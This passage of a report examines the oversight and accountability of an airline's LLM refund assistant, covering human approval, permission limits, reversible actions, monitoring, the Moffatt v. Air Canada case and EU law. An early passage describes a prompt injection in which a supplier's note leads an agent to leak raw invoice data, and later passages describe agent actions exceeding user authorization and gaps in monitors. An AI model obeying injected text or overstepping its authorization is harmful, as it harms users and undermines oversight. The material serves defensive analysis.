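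Review is even harder when no single action looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

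In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The last column of the table applies those results to the airline's 2% error rate and $300 loss.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | $2.70 |
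| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | $3.40 |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | $4.05 |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | $4.55 |

Only the last two displays would justify a $4 review, and the difference between them could be due to chance. With the last display, reviewers also rejected 14% of legitimate requests. If each wrong rejection cost the airline $4 to sort out, the remaining benefit would disappear. Real reviewers might do worse, because someone who sees one error in 50 requests has less reason to stay alert than a volunteer who sees one in two.

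Frequent prompts add to the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the approved actions may have been harmless. Incident reports are more direct evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 of them and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to their files.

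Adding a person can also make a good system worse. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. The airline should therefore test its reviewers with planted errors, as it tests its LLM judge.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Limits enforced by software work even when nobody is paying attention. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gives its agent read-only access, so the agent can write bug reports for engineers but can't change live systems. The airline's payment tool already enforces R4's limit on each ticket. It should also limit total daily refunds, because the same mistake could be repeated in a thousand payments that are each within R4's limit.

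Claude Code's auto mode limits actions according to the damage they could do. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because developers can review those changes later. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as most shell commands. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) leaves unclear whether the agent may overwrite the project's history. A better reviewing model can't fully solve this problem, because the request is ambiguous.

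A limit on the number of steps between checks can follow from how reliable each step is. If each step is right with probability p when all earlier steps were right, and τ is the required chance that every step since the last check was right, Li and colleagues calculate the longest permissible run as:

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, an agent can take ten steps, and most of the surveyed teams stayed within that limit. With p = 0.999, it can take 105, so a limit that suited the models of 2025 may now be too strict. The formula doesn't account for how much harm a wrong step can do, so Li and colleagues also call for a check before any serious irreversible action.

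A company can also remove approval requirements gradually. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes letting a type of action run without approval once people accept about 95% of the agent's proposals for it unchanged, while irreversible actions always need approval. The threshold comes from one practitioner's article, and nobody has measured how well it works. If the other 5% were payment errors, they would cost the airline an average of $15 per payment. Approval rates can also rise because reviewers are tired and stop looking carefully, so an agent could be given more freedom without becoming more reliable. It's safer to use error rates from cases that someone has checked thoroughly.

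### Actions that can be undone

An error does less harm if the airline can reverse it. Stoica and colleagues suggest saving the system's state before each operation, or recording each operation with the one that would undo it. The system has to prepare for a reversal before it acts. For example, in *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its contents, because the deletion destroys the information needed to restore it. The paper treats payments and outgoing email as impossible to reverse.

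Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- A complete record of that state exists.
- The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Restoring a file to exactly its earlier state can still do harm. In experiments, restoring the saved version erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, but when the edits overlapped, the software left the conflict unresolved.

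The airline can make a payment reversible for a while by holding it for an hour before sending the money. This would give the booking record time to update, so code could catch the double refund from two browser windows. But canceling the payment doesn't undo a promise that the customer has already read, so the airline should hold the reply as well. The assistant's permissions might then look like this:

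| Action | If it goes wrong | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Search the policy or read a booking | Nothing in the airline's records changes. | Not needed |
| Pay an ordinary refund and send the reply | The airline can cancel both within an hour. | Not needed while the upper limit on the error rate is below 1.33% |
| Decide a case in which the customer mentions an illness | The decision depends on judgment that the policy doesn't contain. | Always needed, under R8 |
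| Send passenger records outside the airline | Nobody can undo the disclosure. | Not applicable, because the assistant has no tool for it |

### Monitoring after release

An error rate measured before release can become outdated when customers send different kinds of requests. Stoica and colleagues propose measuring performance at release and comparing later measurements with that result. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues use an LLM judge to send low-confidence answers to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

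Random sampling is slow to detect a moderate decline in accuracy. Suppose the airline pays 2,000 refunds a week and staff check 100 of them at random. Over four weeks, they would expect to find two errors if the error rate is 0.5%, and eight if it is 2%. If six errors in four weeks trigger an investigation, the chance of a false alarm at the 0.5% rate is about 2%, and the chance of detecting the 2% rate is about 81%. After four weeks at the 2% rate, the assistant would have made about 160 wrong payments, costing $48,000.

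A larger sample would shorten the delay, but each extra review would cost $4. To limit the damage from sudden failures, the airline can have code pause all payments if the hourly total exceeds three times its usual level. Payments still in their one-hour hold would stop too, and staff could approve refunds individually until engineers found the cause.

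## Using specifications to assign responsibility and audit systems

The airline monitors its assistant for its own benefit, but a customer who loses money because of a wrong reply has to convince an outsider, such as a court or a regulator, who has never seen the system and usually can't rerun it. The outsider needs a standard to judge the reply against, which a specification can supply, and a record of what the system did, which a trace can supply. Old test results help to show whether the company was careful. The best-known dispute over a chatbot's refund advice shows how much a tribunal can decide with far less evidence.

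### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but didn't get the reduced fare. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

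In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five points. The last column of the table lists records that the refund assistant's owner could keep for a similar dispute.

| Point to prove | What the tribunal relied on | Record an airline could keep |
|---|---|---|
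| The airline owed a duty of care | Moffatt was its customer | The booking |
| The statement was misleading | Moffatt's screenshot and the airline's own webpage | The trace and the dated policy |
| The airline was careless | It didn't explain why customers should trust the webpage over the chatbot | Test results and monitoring reports |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt booked at once and kept pursuing the refund | The times of the reply and the booking |
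| Moffatt lost money as a result | A fare of about $380 each way, quoted by phone | The fares for that date |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline's defense based on its tariff (its contract with passengers) failed because it did not produce the terms. It also produced no evidence of the bereavement fare, and the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline.

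The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, at $670.88, because by the tribunal's own itemized figures Moffatt paid $1,640.36 and should have paid $969.48. The decision gives these totals as $1,630.36 and $979.48. Readers can find both errors because the decision lists every fare, charge and tax. Being able to find errors this way is also a good reason to record the steps behind an automated decision.

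The tribunal awarded damages for carelessness, although Stoica and colleagues describe the outcome as an order to honor the wrong policy. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defense. Nobody knows how much testing would be enough, and this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

The tribunal used the airline's webpage as the standard and a screenshot as the trace, so it didn't need a written specification of the chatbot. But Moffatt happened to save that screenshot, and a customer who kept nothing would have depended on the airline's records.

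### Which specification would have caught the error

Stoica and colleagues propose two remedies for this failure. One of them, clarifying questions, would probably not have helped, because the reply addressed bereavement fares directly and stated a clear but wrong rule.

The other remedy, checking replies against the policy, would have worked only if the check used the right source. The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot used a language model, though writers often cite the case as an example of hallucination. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 90-day rule may have come from an old script or another company document. If so, the reply would have passed a check against that document.

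R5 in the refund assistant's contract forbids it from stating any refund rule that is not in the current policy. To enforce R5, the airline has to name one document as the current policy and make every other text follow it. It can then add a test in which a customer who has already flown asks for a bereavement fare and the expected answer is no. It can also check whether the chatbot, the website and the telephone staff give contradictory answers to the same question.

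R8 provides separate protection by sending any request that mentions a death to a member of staff. This would have prevented the chatbot's reply if the assistant had recognized the situation and the employee had known the rule.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its technical requirements to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically.

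According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act originally set dates in August 2026 and August 2027.

The refund assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, since Annex III doesn't list airline customer service. The Act's main requirement for such a chatbot, in force since August 2026, is that people know they are dealing with an AI system. A chatbot could meet that requirement and still give customers wrong information about refunds, as Air Canada's did.

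Article 15 doesn't specify what level of accuracy is "appropriate", so it states a goal without a usable check. Technical standards are supposed to supply one. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one of these standards, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

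The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 the Journal had cited one standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft, with publication planned for January 2027. A company can therefore already gain a legal presumption that it organizes its work properly, but not that its system is accurate.

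The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, acknowledges that late standards helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. This is good evidence that a requirement needs a solution specification as well as a statement.

### Product liability and NIST

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. The tribunal drew a similar inference against Air Canada. A court must also presume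 a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a clear legal specification can make a claim much easier to prove.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data files. A wrong promise about a refund causes only financial loss, so a customer like Moffatt would still have to rely on contract, consumer or negligence law.

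NIST's guidance in the United States is voluntary. Pan and colleagues describe two parts of it in their paper on reliability engineering. The AI Risk Management Framework divides an organization's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A newer draft, TEVV-Athlon, describes a four-stage evaluation method: state the objectives, build an evaluation for the context, apply the measurements and question the resulting evidence. NIST's 2026 request for information about the security of AI agents gathered comments and imposed no duties. An auditor can use these documents to structure questions, but the airline still has to define what counts as a wrong refund.

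### When a supplier changes its model

Suppose the airline rents its drafting model from one company and its policy search from another. The model supplier installs an update, and the next day the assistant promises a customer a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The customer's claim is against the airline, as Moffatt's was, because the promise came from the airline's service. Whether the airline can recover the money from a supplier depends mostly on its contract with that supplier and on evidence about what changed.

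The table shows a division that the three companies could write into their contracts. It is a proposal and does not describe existing law.

| What the records show | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The supplier had promised a fixed model version but changed it without notice, and the saved results show that the old version handled the same request correctly. | Model supplier |
| The supplier gave the agreed notice, and the airline didn't retest. | Airline |
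| The search returned last year's policy labeled as current, although the airline had supplied the new one. | Search provider |
| The search labeled the policy as out of date, and the airline's code ignored the label. | Airline |
| Every component met its contract, but the combination failed. | Airline, because it designed the combination |

The last row covers failures like the double refund from two browser windows. Pan and colleagues give another example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a model presents it as current and a technician follows it. In the airline's case, someone has to be responsible for checking policy dates. If no contract assigns that duty, the company that combined the components is usually in the best position to notice the gap.

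To use such a table, the airline needs traces that record the version of every component, a dated record of notices from suppliers and a set of test requests that both sides accept. The supplier's published promises are a weak substitute because Moshood and colleagues found that outsiders can't test many of them. In a better clause, the supplier would promise to keep a named version available for 90 days after giving notice of a change, so that the airline can compare the two versions before it switches.

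Some laws require parts of this arrangement. Article 25 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and most companies that supply their tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component and the maker of the whole product can both be liable. The directive also doesn't let a manufacturer escape liability for a defect caused by an update under its control just because the product was sound when first sold.

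The rules for suppliers' internal organization are less useful to the airline. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, suppliers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm should assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). An auditor can use these assignments to identify whom to question at the supplier, but they don't determine how a loss is divided between the supplier and its customers.

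### Whether specifications should be mandatory

The main argument for compulsory specifications is that companies have a reason to keep their promises vague. An airline that promises "helpful answers" is hard to prove wrong, but critics can test a promise of "no more than one wrong refund decision in 200". Individual customers can't demand such figures and rarely have the traces to check them. A legal duty makes the company that controls the system responsible for this work. Vagueness can also hurt a company, as when Air Canada lost its case partly because it had so little evidence to offer, but this protects only the few customers who bring a claim.

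Requiring documents can also reward companies for paperwork alone. A quality management standard can require a company to record who approved its chatbot without ensuring that the chatbot's answers are correct. Similarly, the verified programs without postconditions passed verification without proof that their output was correct. An auditor should therefore read the company's procedures and also check the chatbot's replies to a random sample of past requests against the policy.

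Another danger is that the law locks in a weak test. The first AI Act standard reached the Official Journal 41 months after the Commission's request. Models have improved quickly, for example on the Remote Labor Index, so an accuracy threshold based on 2023 models would probably be far too low now. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up drafting, under which some AI standards can skip the usual final vote and defer comments to a later version. This trade-off is reasonable only if the later version arrives before companies have built their systems around the first one.

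Large companies may also gain an advantage, partly because much of the cost is fixed. If documentation and audits cost $50,000 a year, an airline that handles ten million requests a year pays half a cent per request, while one that handles 20,000 pays $2.50. To address this, the 2026 regulation extends some of the Act's relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones.

Influence over the standards is harder to correct. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies dominate the bodies that write the rules for their own products. The committees need the companies' expertise, and company presence alone doesn't prove that a standard is weak. But outsiders can't easily judge whether it is weak while the process is closed. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, objected that the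 AI committee's agendas, minutes and membership were not public. In the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address the lack of transparency.

These objections are strongest against fixed tests and detailed procedures. They are weaker against a duty to define failure, publish a measured error rate for the current version and keep traces long enough for customers to complain. Such records don't become obsolete when models improve, and a careful company needs most of them anyway. Traces create privacy risks because they may contain details of an illness or a death, so the law would also have to limit who can read them and for how long. Fixed minimum tests make more sense for systems that can injure people, since a published error rate does little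 for someone already injured.
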